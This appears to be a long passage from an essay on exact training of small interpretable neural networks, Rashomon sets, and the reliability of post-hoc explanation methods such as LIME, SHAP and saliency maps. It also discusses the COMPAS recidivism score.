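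The second result does apply to small networks. Froese and Hertrich turn the problem of separating two sets of points with two hyperplanes into a training problem for four ReLU units. Two units form an upward step and the other two a downward step. W[1]-hardness means that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can keep the exponent of N fixed as the number of features grows. Brand and colleagues cite earlier work by Froese and co-authors that gives a sharper limit. Even for a single hidden unit, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of features.

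These theorems mostly concern networks that predict numbers, with a loss such as squared error. Minimising classification errors is no easier, since it is NP-hard even for a linear classifier when the number of features can grow. Researchers can still reduce the constant factors, discard candidates early or exploit regularities in real data, but an exact algorithm is unlikely to handle 20 features as reliably as Deep-ICE handles two.

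### One convex problem for all the splits

In 2020, Pilanci and Ergen reformulated training as a single large convex problem that includes every possible split, which avoids trying combinations of splits one by one. Each split gets two candidate units, one that adds to the score and one that subtracts from it, and linear inequalities keep each candidate consistent with its split. The score is then linear in all the weights, as in the third step of Arora and colleagues' algorithm.

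The size of this problem depends on the number of splits, not on K. With 704 examples and two features, there are 494,914 splits with two candidates each, and every candidate has two weights and a constant, for a total of 2,969,484 unknowns. This is a single large problem, whereas Deep-ICE has to check 122 billion configurations. The number of splits still grows as N to the power D, so ten features would be infeasible here too.

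The method needs regularisation, a penalty on large weights that the developer adds to the loss. Without it, the solver could use hundreds of thousands of candidates at once. The penalty for each unit is half the sum of its squared weights, multiplied by a number β that the developer chooses.

The reformulation depends on this penalty. Suppose the weights going into a unit have a length of 4 and its output weight is 1. The penalty before multiplying by β is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5. Rescaling the unit so that both numbers are 2 leaves its output unchanged and lowers the penalty to 4, which is the product of the two. Every unit in the best network is balanced like this, so its penalty is the length of its combined weight vector. That length is convex, and penalising it tends to set most candidates to exactly zero, leaving the rest as the hidden units.

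The solver determines how many units remain, and there can be as many as N + 1. The result is a proven optimum for a network of a given size only if the network has at least that many units. This conflicts with the aim of having few units. A developer can't simply add a limit of three units, because such a limit is not convex, and choosing the best three candidates would again require searching through combinations.

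The developer could reduce the conflict by raising β until only three units remain. The resulting network would be optimal for the penalised loss, even compared with much wider networks, a stronger guarantee than Deep-ICE provides. But a high β also shrinks the remaining weights, which can make the predictions worse. No value of β is certain to give a network that is both small and accurate.

He and colleagues raise two objections to this approach when discussing later work by Bai and co-authors. They consider the running time of general-purpose solvers unpredictable, and they note that a convex loss is easier to minimise than the number of errors. The second objection matters more, because their evidence for the first comes from solvers applied to the 0–1 loss, while convex problems have solvers with guaranteed polynomial running times.

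### Cutting planes and mixed-integer programs

Other exact methods remove large parts of the search space without listing every candidate. A cutting-plane method keeps a region that must contain the solution, tests a point near its centre, and uses the result to cut part of the region away. *Active Learning of Deep Neural Networks via Gradient-Free Cutting Planes* (2024) applies this approach to training networks and choosing new training examples, and describes the resulting weights as optimal. Such guarantees usually require the acceptable weights to form a convex set, but those of a ReLU network generally do not unless the developer first fixes which units are on for each example.

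Mixed-integer programming is a more direct alternative to Deep-ICE. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For a two-layer ReLU network, the developer can give each example one yes–no unknown per unit, to record whether the unit is on, and one more to record whether the network gets the example wrong. With 704 examples and two units, this gives 2,112 yes–no unknowns.

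This approach would avoid several of Deep-ICE's problems. The weights remain ordinary unknowns, so the solver can set how steep each unit is. The data don't have to be in general position, and the developer can keep duplicates. The developer can also add constraints that make the network easier to read, such as a limit on the number of features per unit or a rule that more past offences never lower the predicted risk. But the developer has to set a maximum size for the weights and a minimum distance between each score and zero, and the proof holds only within those limits.

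Solvers for these problems use branch and bound. They fix some of the yes–no unknowns, calculate the lowest number of errors still possible, and abandon that branch if it can't beat the best network found so far. A developer who stops the solver early still gets the best network so far and a lower bound on the number of errors. For example, the solver might have found a network with 16 errors and proved that no network makes fewer than 12. Deep-ICE also produces usable networks before it finishes, but it gives no such bound.

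The disadvantage is that the running time can grow exponentially with the number of examples. He and Little tested this for linear classifiers. For 150 examples with three features, they estimated that ICE would need at most 1.2 seconds, while a specialised branch-and-bound algorithm by Nguyen and Sanner would need about 317 years in the worst case. GLPK, a free general mixed-integer solver, was faster than that algorithm on small datasets but less predictable, and it had not finished some problems after three hours. Commercial solvers may do better. Enumeration is the safer choice for two or three features. With ten features it is impossible, but a mixed-integer solver may finish if the data let it discard most branches early.

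## What a proven optimum adds

On a dataset with 704 examples and two features, gradient descent produced a rank-2 maxout neuron that misclassified 25 examples. An exact search found one that misclassified 16, the fewest possible for any rank-2 maxout neuron on this data. People read both neurons as two linear rules joined by "or", so the optimum is no harder to read. This example is the simplest argument for premise 3.

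### Fewer errors from the same form

He and colleagues also give results for linear classifiers on these 704 examples, including a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the line with the widest gap between the two classes while allowing some examples on the wrong side. He and Little tried logistic regression on the same data.

| Model | Training method | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the larger class | none | 53 |
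| Rank-2 maxout neuron | gradient descent | 25 |
| Linear | logistic regression | 24 |
| Linear | SVM | 23 |
| Linear | exact | 19 |
| Rank-2 maxout neuron | exact | 16 |

Neither paper reports the 53 errors in the first row, but they follow from the score of one method that He and colleagues tested. It scored 92.47% on both training and held-out data, whatever the value of K. A model that put every example in the larger class would get the same score, with 53 errors, if that class had 651 members.

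Replacing the SVM with the exact maxout neuron removes seven errors. Exactness removes four of them, because the best possible line makes 19 errors and the SVM makes 23, and the second hyperplane removes the other three. The exact maxout neuron makes nine fewer errors than the one trained by gradient descent, but that gap may overstate the value of exactness, because gradient descent wasted one of its two hyperplanes on this dataset and a luckier run might have closed part of the gap. All these gains are small compared with the 29 errors that logistic regression avoids by fitting an ordinary line.

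Reducing errors is useful in any model, but a good search for weights is more valuable when the network has to be interpretable. The developer of a black box can reduce training errors more easily by adding hidden units. A developer who has limited the network to two or three units so that people can read it has to find better weights for those units instead.

### What the certificate is good for

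An exact algorithm also proves that its solution is optimal, in this case that no rank-2 maxout neuron makes fewer than 16 errors on the 704 examples. With that proof, a developer can stop searching for a better one, whereas even after a hundred restarts of gradient descent she wouldn't know whether the next run would improve the result.

A certificate like this is more useful for a readable model than for an unreadable one, though equally valid for both, because someone may have to decide whether to give up readability for accuracy. Rudin discusses a possible legal rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under such a rule, a company wanting to use a black box would have to argue that no such model exists. Failing to find one would be weak evidence. An exact algorithm could determine whether one exists within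 a given class of models, but only for accuracy on the training data.

The certificate is less useful to someone the model has misclassified. It proves that any rank-2 maxout neuron would misclassify at least 16 people, but a different neuron with 16 errors might have classified that person correctly and someone else incorrectly.

### Telling a bad algorithm from too narrow a class

When a simple model performs poorly, the algorithm may have failed to find a good one, or the model class may not contain one. Rudin argues that developers who use heuristics have difficulty telling which has happened.

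Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, disputes how the statistician Leo Breiman graded decision trees in 2001. He gave them A+ for interpretability but only B for prediction, and concluded that accurate models usually have to be complex. The trees he had in mind came from CART, an algorithm he and three colleagues published in 1984. CART chooses its splits one at a time and then prunes the tree, without minimising any overall measure of error. Rudin objects that Breiman graded all decision trees by the output of one heuristic, when better trees might have existed that CART could not find. She adds that a computer in 1984 could hardly have done more, and that later algorithms do find accurate small trees.

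The same mistake would have been easy to make with the 704 examples. A developer who saw 25 errors from the maxout neuron and 23 from the SVM could reasonably have decided that a second hyperplane was useless, and perhaps moved on to a much larger network. The exact result shows that the problem was the training. The exact linear result shows that no linear classifier can make fewer than 19 training errors, so a developer who needs fewer has to change the features or the model class.

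Only the second of these conclusions, that lines are too limited, needs a proof, because every line has to be ruled out. Finding a maxout neuron with fewer errors was enough to show that gradient descent had failed, and a good heuristic could have found one. Even without a proven optimum, a lower bound from a branch-and-bound solver would show that lines are too limited if it is higher than the number of errors the developer can accept.

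Rudin's argument applies to any class of models, including very large networks. When the class is interpretable, a developer who blames it for the training algorithm's failure may abandon a readable model for no good reason.

### Results on held-out cases

He and colleagues tested their method on 11 datasets from a public repository, using five-fold cross-validation, which means training on about four fifths of the data and testing on the rest, five times. The results are labeled as errors in the table captions, but they are accuracies, so higher is better.

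Only the five K = 1 results that He and colleagues mark with a star come from exact training. For the rest, they used a heuristic:

1. Shuffle the data and divide it into small blocks.
2. Find the optimal classifier for each block, and keep the best classifiers together with their blocks.
3. Merge these blocks into a smaller dataset, called a coreset, and repeat until it is small enough for the exact algorithm.
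4. Run the exact algorithm on the coreset.

The results show that the final classifiers are not always optimal for the full data. A rank-3 neuron can match any rank-2 neuron by using one of its linear functions twice, so the optimum for K = 3 can never have more training errors than the optimum for K = 2. Yet on seven of the 11 datasets, the reported training accuracy is lower for K = 3 than for K = 2. On the dataset labelled SO, gradient descent with K = 3 reached a training accuracy of 78.33%, higher than any of the three Deep-ICE results.

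These are some of the accuracies on held-out cases, in per cent:

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Deep-ICE, K = 1 | Deep-ICE, K = 2 | Gradient descent, K = 2 | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicepath | 704 | 2 | 97.59 (exact) | 97.59 | 97.02 | 97.02 |
| Sepsis | 975 | 3 | 92.88 (exact) | 95.26 | 92.55 | 92.43 |
| HB | 283 | 3 | 75.44 (exact) | 77.19 | 75.26 | 71.23 |
| BT | 502 | 4 | 76.36 (exact) | 77.98 | 73.54 | 70.14 |
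| Ai4i | 10,000 | 6 | 97.40 | 97.82 | 97.02 | 96.48 |
| SO | 1,941 | 27 | 76.03 | 75.33 | 71.71 | 70.80 |

On Voicepath, the dataset with 704 examples, the exact linear classifier and the K = 2 neuron each made about 17 errors across the five test sets, while the SVM and the gradient-descent neuron each made about 21. The second hyperplane raised training accuracy from 96.94% to 97.76% but did not reduce test errors, so a developer who cared about readability would choose the linear classifier.

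On all 11 datasets, Deep-ICE with K = 2 was more accurate on held-out cases than the SVM and than gradient descent with one, two or three hyperplanes. These K = 2 results all come from the heuristic, so they are good evidence that a better search is worth having, but not evidence for the value of a proof.

The effect of exactness alone is clearest where both methods trained a linear classifier. On four of the five datasets with starred results, the exact classifier beat gradient descent by 0.45 to 2.8 percentage points. These gains were about as large as the variation in results between test sets, or smaller. The fifth dataset is the one with only 72 cases.

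The tables omit the simplest comparison, a model that always predicts the larger class. Its accuracy seems to be 92.47% on Voicepath, 94.05% on Sepsis and 96.61% on Ai4i, because one method got these same figures in both training and testing. (He and colleagues call that method EXACT, short for "expected accuracy optimization", but it does not prove that its solution is optimal.) On Sepsis, the optimal line therefore did worse on held-out cases than a rule that ignores the patient's data. With other splits of the same dataset, He and Little got 94.15% from the exact line, barely above the rule.

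He and colleagues also left out logistic regression, decision trees, boosted trees and wider networks. Their results can't show how much accuracy a developer gives up by limiting the network to three hyperplanes, or whether another readable model would have done better.

One of the starred results is hard to reconcile with exact training. He and Little report that the best linear classifier for all 502 cases in BT has an accuracy of 78.69%. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, each case belongs to four of the five training sets, so this classifier would also average about 78.69% on those sets, and the optimum for each set would do at least as well. He and Little's average of 79.50% fits this, but He and colleagues report 77.13%. They may have divided the data or counted errors differently, but a hospital that relied on the certificate would want to know the reason.

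How He and colleagues chose between candidate classifiers may also have affected their results. The heuristic returns a list of good classifiers, which they see as an advantage because developers can choose among them by "validation or test performance". Choosing by test performance would make the reported accuracy too high, because the test cases would already have been used to pick the classifier. They don't say which method they used in their experiments.

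### Overfitting

One objection to minimising training errors is that the optimum may fit accidents of the training data. He et al. partly accept this, writing that "exact optimality on training data is often unnecessary" because such a solution may do badly on new cases.

He and Little's reply is that very simple models have little room to overfit. They cite a theorem about linear classifiers which says that, with high probability,

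test error ≤ training error + O(√(log(N/(D + 1)) / (N/(D + 1))))

The O means the second term may include an unspecified constant factor. Because the inequality holds for every linear classifier at once, the one with the lowest training error also has the best guarantee. But the guarantee is too loose to justify choosing one of these classifiers over another. With 704 examples and two features, the second term is about 15 percentage points before multiplying by the constant, while the exact line and the SVM's line differ by only 0.6 points in training error.

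The exact line overfit at least once in He and Little's experiments. On the CR dataset, which has 89 cases and six features, it was more accurate than the SVM in training (95.49% to 92.11%) but less accurate on held-out cases (83.33% to 85.56%). He and Little conclude from their other results that an optimal solution doesn't necessarily overfit. That modest claim is correct, but a developer with few cases and many features should still expect some overfitting.

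He and colleagues also examined every linear classifier that made fewer training errors than the SVM. An average HB training set had about 8,900 of these, and 61% of them were also more accurate than the SVM on held-out cases. On Voicepath the figure was 44%. Beating the SVM in training therefore did not guarantee beating it in testing, although these figures cover every classifier that did better in training, not only the best one.

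### Training errors and the real goal

The number of training errors may also be the wrong thing to minimise, as it was for the pneumonia patients. Voicepath has only about 53 cases in its smaller class. If all 16 of the optimal neuron's errors fell in that class, the neuron would misclassify about 30% of those cases, and a reader could not tell this from the total.

An enumeration algorithm can penalize some errors more than others, because the total loss still depends only on which cases the classifier gets wrong. He et al. make the broader claim that their algorithm can use any computable loss. This is doubtful for the logistic loss, which also depends on the size of the network's weights. Infinitely many sets of weights split the data the same way, and their logistic losses can differ.

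People who use a model often want a probability. A doctor might send a patient home at a 1% risk of death but not at 5%. Training a model to minimise errors doesn't provide probabilities, because the size of a maxout neuron's score has no fixed meaning. A developer could estimate the risks afterwards by grouping past patients by score and counting the deaths in each group, but the proof of optimality would not cover these estimates.

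The certificate also stops applying when the data change. Rudin describes a neural network for chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which described the type of machine and not the patient's lungs. An optimal model can rely on the same kind of clue, and it may fail in a hospital with different machines. People might notice the clue in a readable model, as they noticed the asthma rule, but a proof of optimality would not reveal it.

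Developers often change the data themselves. From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using records that went back to the 1880s. Elaborate methods did no better than logistic regression, and the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression models. Their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm. Each such correction makes the previous proof of optimality obsolete, so a developer would do better to use a fast approximate method while the data are still changing and prove optimality at the end.

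### Many models that are almost as good

The objection that bears most directly on interpretability is that many different models may be as good as the optimum, or nearly so. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the near-optimal set for a class of models F and a margin θ as

R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

Here L is the average training loss and f* is a model with the lowest possible loss. The near-optimal set is called the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. For the 704 examples and a margin of one percentage point, it contains every rank-2 maxout neuron with at most 23 errors. That includes the exact line, with 19 errors, and the SVM's line, with 23, because a line is a rank-2 neuron whose two linear functions are the same.

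Models in this set can give different impressions of which features matter. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared several models on the FICO credit data. Logistic regression had a test accuracy of 73.1%, and the two-layer additive model with ten subscales had 73.8%. To measure how much each model relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature's values among the borrowers and recorded how much the loss rose. Shuffling the revolving debt feature raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but had no effect on the additive model. Someone who read only one of these models would conclude either that revolving debt was crucial to predicting default or that it didn't matter, depending on the model. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, points out that testing on held-out data doesn't remove this problem, because models that use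 the data in very different ways can be equally accurate there too.

A proof of optimality does not remove it either, because several models can be exactly optimal. Suppose a lender has records of five borrowers, where m is the number of missed payments and d is the debt in tens of thousands of euros. Two linear rules predict default when their sum is positive:

- Payments rule: 5m + d − 10
- Debt rule: m + 5d − 10

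| Borrower | m | d | Outcome | Payments rule | Debt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | repaid | −9 | −5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | repaid | −5 | −9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | defaulted | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | defaulted | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | repaid | 14 | 14 |

Both rules misclassify only borrower 5. No line can classify all five borrowers correctly, because the point halfway between the two defaulters, (3.5, 3.5), lies on the straight line from borrower 5 to the point halfway between borrowers 1 and 2. Both rules are therefore proven optima. Yet the first gives a missed payment five times the weight of 10,000 euros of debt, while the second gives it one fifth the weight. The debt rule also rejects a new applicant with no missed payments and a debt of 30,000 euros, whom the payments rule accepts.

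The weights that people would read are therefore partly arbitrary, even in a linear model. The two rules are different functions, so this arbitrariness does not come from reordering or rescaling hidden units, which leaves the function unchanged.

He and colleagues found the same effect in real data. For each set of training predictions that beat the SVM, they compared two planes that produce it, one that passes through training cases and one computed by linear programming. Sepsis had an average of 5.8 such sets. On held-out cases, an average of one of the planes that pass through training cases beat the SVM, compared with 4.6 of the planes from linear programming. The two planes in each pair give the same predictions on the training cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of plane, which the training errors don't determine.

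A developer can narrow the choice by adding a second criterion. Among the classifiers with the fewest errors, she could look for the one with the fewest non-zero weights, or require that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk. An exact algorithm could then prove that the chosen model is best by both criteria.

Another option is to minimise a smooth loss with a penalty on large weights, as in the convex reformulation of two-layer ReLU networks. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) describes all the optimal networks for this problem. In general there are several, and they differ in more than the order of their units. With a loss such as squared error, all the optimal networks agree on the score of each training example. They also draw their hidden units from one fixed list of directions and differ only in how much of each direction they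 use. The paper provides a pruning method that starts from any optimal network and removes units until no smaller subset of the remaining units would be optimal. A reader could trust the directions of the units in the pruned network more than in a network that only minimises the number of errors, although different pruned networks may still exist.

Rudin and colleagues consider it too narrow for an algorithm to return a single model. They want developers to find all the near-optimal models so that people who know the field can choose among them. An exact enumeration algorithm such as Deep-ICE already evaluates every candidate, so it could keep all those within a few errors of the best. A parole board could then pick one in which past offences never lower the predicted risk. For a small network, this list might be more useful than the optimum itself.

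Near-optimal sets are likely to be large in the settings that *Deep-ICE* uses to justify exact training. Whether a prisoner will reoffend depends on many things that no dataset contains, so people with identical records have different outcomes. Rudin and colleagues explain that this noise makes overfitting easier, so developers have to use simpler classes of models, in which a larger share of models is near-optimal. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that this share fell on 19 datasets as decision trees and linear models became more complex. If good models are that common, a developer may find one without an exact algorithm, and there is little reason to prefer the single best model to the others.

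Semenova and colleagues suggest choosing a model's complexity by the size of the near-optimal set. On all 52 datasets they tried, enlarging the model class at first reduced the lowest training error, while the share of models in the class that were near-optimal stayed about the same or grew. After a certain point, where they recommend stopping, the error hardly improved and the share shrank. An exact algorithm would help a developer find this point when choosing K, because a heuristic might miss the improvement that another hyperplane makes possible.

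A large near-optimal set also doesn't guarantee that a heuristic will find a model in it. The set for the 704 examples is large enough to include an ordinary SVM, but not the maxout neuron that gradient descent produced, which makes 25 errors. The developer could discover this only by comparing the neuron with the optimum of 16 errors, or with another model close to that optimum.

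## Explaining deeper networks after training

A lender whose data are too complicated for two or three hidden units could train a large network and explain its decisions afterwards. According to Premise 4, this is worse for high-stakes decisions than using a model people can read directly. The best evidence for the premise comes from explanation methods that gave plausible but false accounts of what a model was doing. But some of these failures can also affect a small network, and the best-known case, a risk score used in American courts, involves a secret model rather than a deep one.

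### How the main methods work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a single prediction with a linear model. It makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data and runs each through the network. It then fits a linear formula to the network's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

For a ReLU network, the result depends on how widely the copies spread. If they all stay in one linear region, a linear model allowed to use every feature matches the region's formula exactly. If they cross a hinge, LIME blends two formulas. Take the network f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 2) at x = 1, where its score peaks. The score has slope 1 on the left and −1 on the right, so the best straight line for copies spread evenly between 0 and 2 is flat. LIME would then give x a weight of zero, as if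 it had no effect, although any small change in x lowers the score.

SHAP uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. Here the features are the team and the network's score is the payoff. If v(S) is the score when the network knows only the features in the set S, feature i gets this much credit:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! · (D − |S| − 1)! / D!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

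The sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. With two features, it reduces to an average of two differences:

φ₁ = ½ · [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ · [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

A network can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP needs a way to remove one. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, describe three. The program can replace the feature with a reference value, average over the values that other people have, or average only over people who share the features that remain. The first is the simplest. Take the invented network f(x) = 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₂ − 2), with an applicant at (4, 1) and a reference person at (1, 4):

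| Features taken from the applicant | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 4) | −2 |
| x₁ | (4, 4) | −2 |
| x₂ | (1, 1) | 0 |
| both | (4, 1) | 6 |

The credit for x₁ is ½ · 0 + ½ · 6 = 3, and the credit for x₂ is ½ · 2 + ½ · 8 = 5. They add up to 8, the whole difference between the applicant and the reference person. With 20 features there are more than a million sets to try, so programs usually estimate the credits from a sample of the sets.

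Saliency maps colour the pixels of an image by their influence on the network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each pixel. In a ReLU network, these slopes are the weights of the linear formula for the region containing the image, so the map is exact for small changes. Rudin objects that a map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one example, a picture's map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "flute".

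A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as having $1,000 less debt. Rudin objects that the "minimal" change may differ from person to person. Paying off $1,000 might take one applicant a week and another a year. A counterfactual also doesn't tell a loan officer how to account for what she knows that isn't in the database.

### Correct answers that disagree

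These methods answer different questions, so they can conflict even when the program calculates each one correctly. For the applicant at (4, 1), they give the following results:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −3 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 12 | −3 |
| Shapley values, compared with (1, 4) | 3 | 5 |
| Shapley values, compared with (0, 0) | 7.5 | −1.5 |

x₂ raises the score in one of the last two rows and lowers it in the other. Both results are correct, because the applicant's x₂ is lower than the first reference person's and higher than the second's. An applicant who is told only that x₂ "contributed 5" can't know that the direction depends on the reference person.

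In 2022, Krishna, Han and colleagues examined such conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They compared six methods by whether they picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same sign. The methods often disagreed, and data scientists who met this in practice tended to choose between them by habit or personal preference. The disagreement doesn't depend on depth, since it also occurs for the network in the table, which has only two hidden units. But unlike a lender with a large network, a lender with a small one can use the formula itself instead of having to choose a method.

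Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover methods, including SHAP, in which the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output, and the credits for a sum of two models are the sum of the credits for each. If the class of models is sufficiently rich, someone who uses these credits to infer how a model responds to a change in a feature may do no better than guessing.

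A second model shows how this can happen:

g(x) = x₁ − (5/3)·x₂ + 11/3

The function g gives the same scores as the invented network at (4, 1) and at (1, 4), and its Shapley values are also 3 and 5. But if the applicant's x₁ falls from 4 to 1, the network's score drops from 6 to 0, while the score of g drops only to 3. Nobody could tell from the Shapley values alone which drop would occur.

Enouen and Liu trace the problem to interactions between features. From the reference person, changing x₁ alone adds nothing to the network's score, changing x₂ alone adds 2, and changing both adds 8. The Shapley formula splits the remaining 6, which comes from the combination, equally between the two features. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP is enough to answer every question about a class of models only if those models have no interactions.

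This leads to a practical test, in which the developer trains an additive model, a sum of separate curves for each feature, on the same data. If it matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, Enouen and Liu consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. They report that additive models with single features or pairs are often among the most accurate available for tabular data, but they found a large gap on a task of classifying photographs of birds. The test is useful, but it weakens the case for explaining a black box, because a lender whose data pass it has trained a readable model that is as accurate and could use that instead.

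### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

Rudin mainly argues that explanations "cannot have perfect fidelity with respect to the original model". If an explanation matched the network everywhere, people could use it in place of the network. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the network somewhere. One that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that people who can't trust the explanation can't trust the network either.

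This is right about explanations that stand in for the whole model, but a narrower explanation can be correct without being equivalent to the network. The linear formula that OpenBox computes for one region is exact throughout that region, even in a network with many layers. Similarly, a counterfactual can be exactly true about one applicant.

The lender can also find many of the wrong 10% by running the network and the explanation on the same applicant and checking whether they agree. What she can't find this way is whether the explanation gives the right reasons. Rudin regards this as the more important problem, and a small example shows why. Suppose a secret risk score depends only on age and halves every 20 years. Everyone in group A is 20 or 60 years old, and everyone in group B is 40. An outsider explains the score with this formula:

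10 − 0.15 · age, plus 1 for members of group A

| Person | Actual score | Outsider's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, aged 20 | 8 | 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 |
| Group B, aged 40 | 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Group A, aged 60 | 2 | 10 − 9 + 1 = 2 |

The formula reproduces every score but wrongly suggests that the score penalises group A. The group term only makes up for the outsider's mistaken assumption that the score falls in a straight line with age. The mistake would show if someone in group A turned 40, because the formula would give 5 and the actual score would be 4.

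### The dispute over COMPAS

Rudin believes something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score, after allowing for prior crimes, later offences, age and gender. The figure was 77% for the separate score that predicts violent crime.

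The regression assumed that age has a straight-line effect. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) tested that assumption. According to the company's documentation, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score, so people with a first arrest and no other risk factors should have the lowest score for their age. If age had a straight-line effect, these lowest scores would form a straight line, but they formed a curve. Each extra year lowered the general score by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that.

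Rudin and colleagues then subtracted this age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as a feature. They used four kinds of model for each of the two scores, and adding race reduced the prediction error in all eight comparisons, but by only 1.5% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They also got a large coefficient for race when they repeated ProPublica's regression, so the two sides disagree about what the coefficient means, not about its size.

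Nobody outside the company can settle this. COMPAS uses 137 questionnaire answers, and Rudin and colleagues had none of those about work, education or drug use. Adding race gave a small but consistent improvement, which would make sense if some of the missing answers are correlated with race. Their curve for age is also a post-hoc explanation of a model they couldn't see, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify it.

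SHAP can produce a similar error. Suppose two features always have the same value and the model uses only one. If SHAP removes a feature by averaging the model's output over people with the same values for the remaining features, each of the two gets half the credit. This is helpful to someone who wants to know which features carry information about the outcome, but it would mislead a court that wants to know which features the model uses.

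COMPAS is weaker evidence for premise 4 than it first appears, because the main obstacle was secrecy. Rudin notes that the documentation describes a model people could interpret if the company published it. A court with full access to a deep network could check whether race was an input and change that input to see how the output changed. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after someone entered a wrong answer on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but couldn't show that it had affected his score. With any published model, deep or shallow, he could have entered the correct answer and compared the scores.

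### Explanations that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular saliency maps hardly depended on what the network had learned. In their first test, they replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that stays the same throughout can't be describing what the network learned. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

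| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | measures the slope for each pixel | map changed, so it passed |
| GradCAM | measures slopes at the last convolutional layer | map changed, so it passed |
| Guided backpropagation | computes the gradient but blocks negative signals at each ReLU unit | failed |
| Guided GradCAM | multiplies the two previous maps | failed |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | weights each slope by the pixel's value | signs changed, but the map still looked like the original |

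The invented network shows how blocking negative signals can hide part of a model. At the input (6, 3), both units are on, and the slopes are 3 for x₁ and −4 for x₂. Guided backpropagation gives 3 and −3 because it leaves out the second unit, which subtracts from the score. If the second unit's output weight were −100 instead of −1, the true slope for x₂ would be −103, but guided backpropagation would still give −3.

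Adebayo and colleagues also warn against judging maps by eye. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. A radiologist could find such a map convincing because it outlines the organ she expects to see.

Researchers have since repaired or replaced the methods that failed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input. When a network was trained on shuffled labels, the original method's map still showed the outline of a handwritten 3, but the new method's map did not. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method tested that left the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, responded to random weights. Some developers now run the check on their own models, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where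 randomising the weights greatly changed the maps. The failures of 2018 therefore do not justify rejecting all saliency maps. However, a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass, so passing does not show that a map is meaningful.

A dishonest developer can also design a model to produce misleading explanations, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP query a model with altered data, which often describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The researchers built classifiers that first predicted whether an input was real or artificial, then discriminated by race on real inputs and used a harmless feature on artificial ones. Because the explanations relied mostly on artificial inputs, they tended to point to the harmless feature, although SHAP was harder to fool than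 LIME.

This attack works on tabular data, including data on criminal defendants, which is the kind of data on which small networks are competitive. A developer could hardly hide such a trick in a published maxout classifier with two rules, because anyone could see a weight on race. Proxies for race would be harder to spot in either kind of model.

### When a partial explanation is enough

Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that an explanation can be useful without being complete or even strictly true. Fleisher made this case in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) by comparing explanations of black boxes to the idealised models scientists use. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it still helps people understand how pressure depends on temperature.

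The main weakness of the comparison is that physicists know when the gas law stops working, for instance at very high pressure, while people who use LIME often don't know when it fails. The test that Enouen and Liu propose partly addresses this problem for SHAP by showing developers when interactions make the credits unreliable. Rudin and Fleisher may also disagree less than they seem to, because Rudin would accept many of these methods under a more modest name, such as "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

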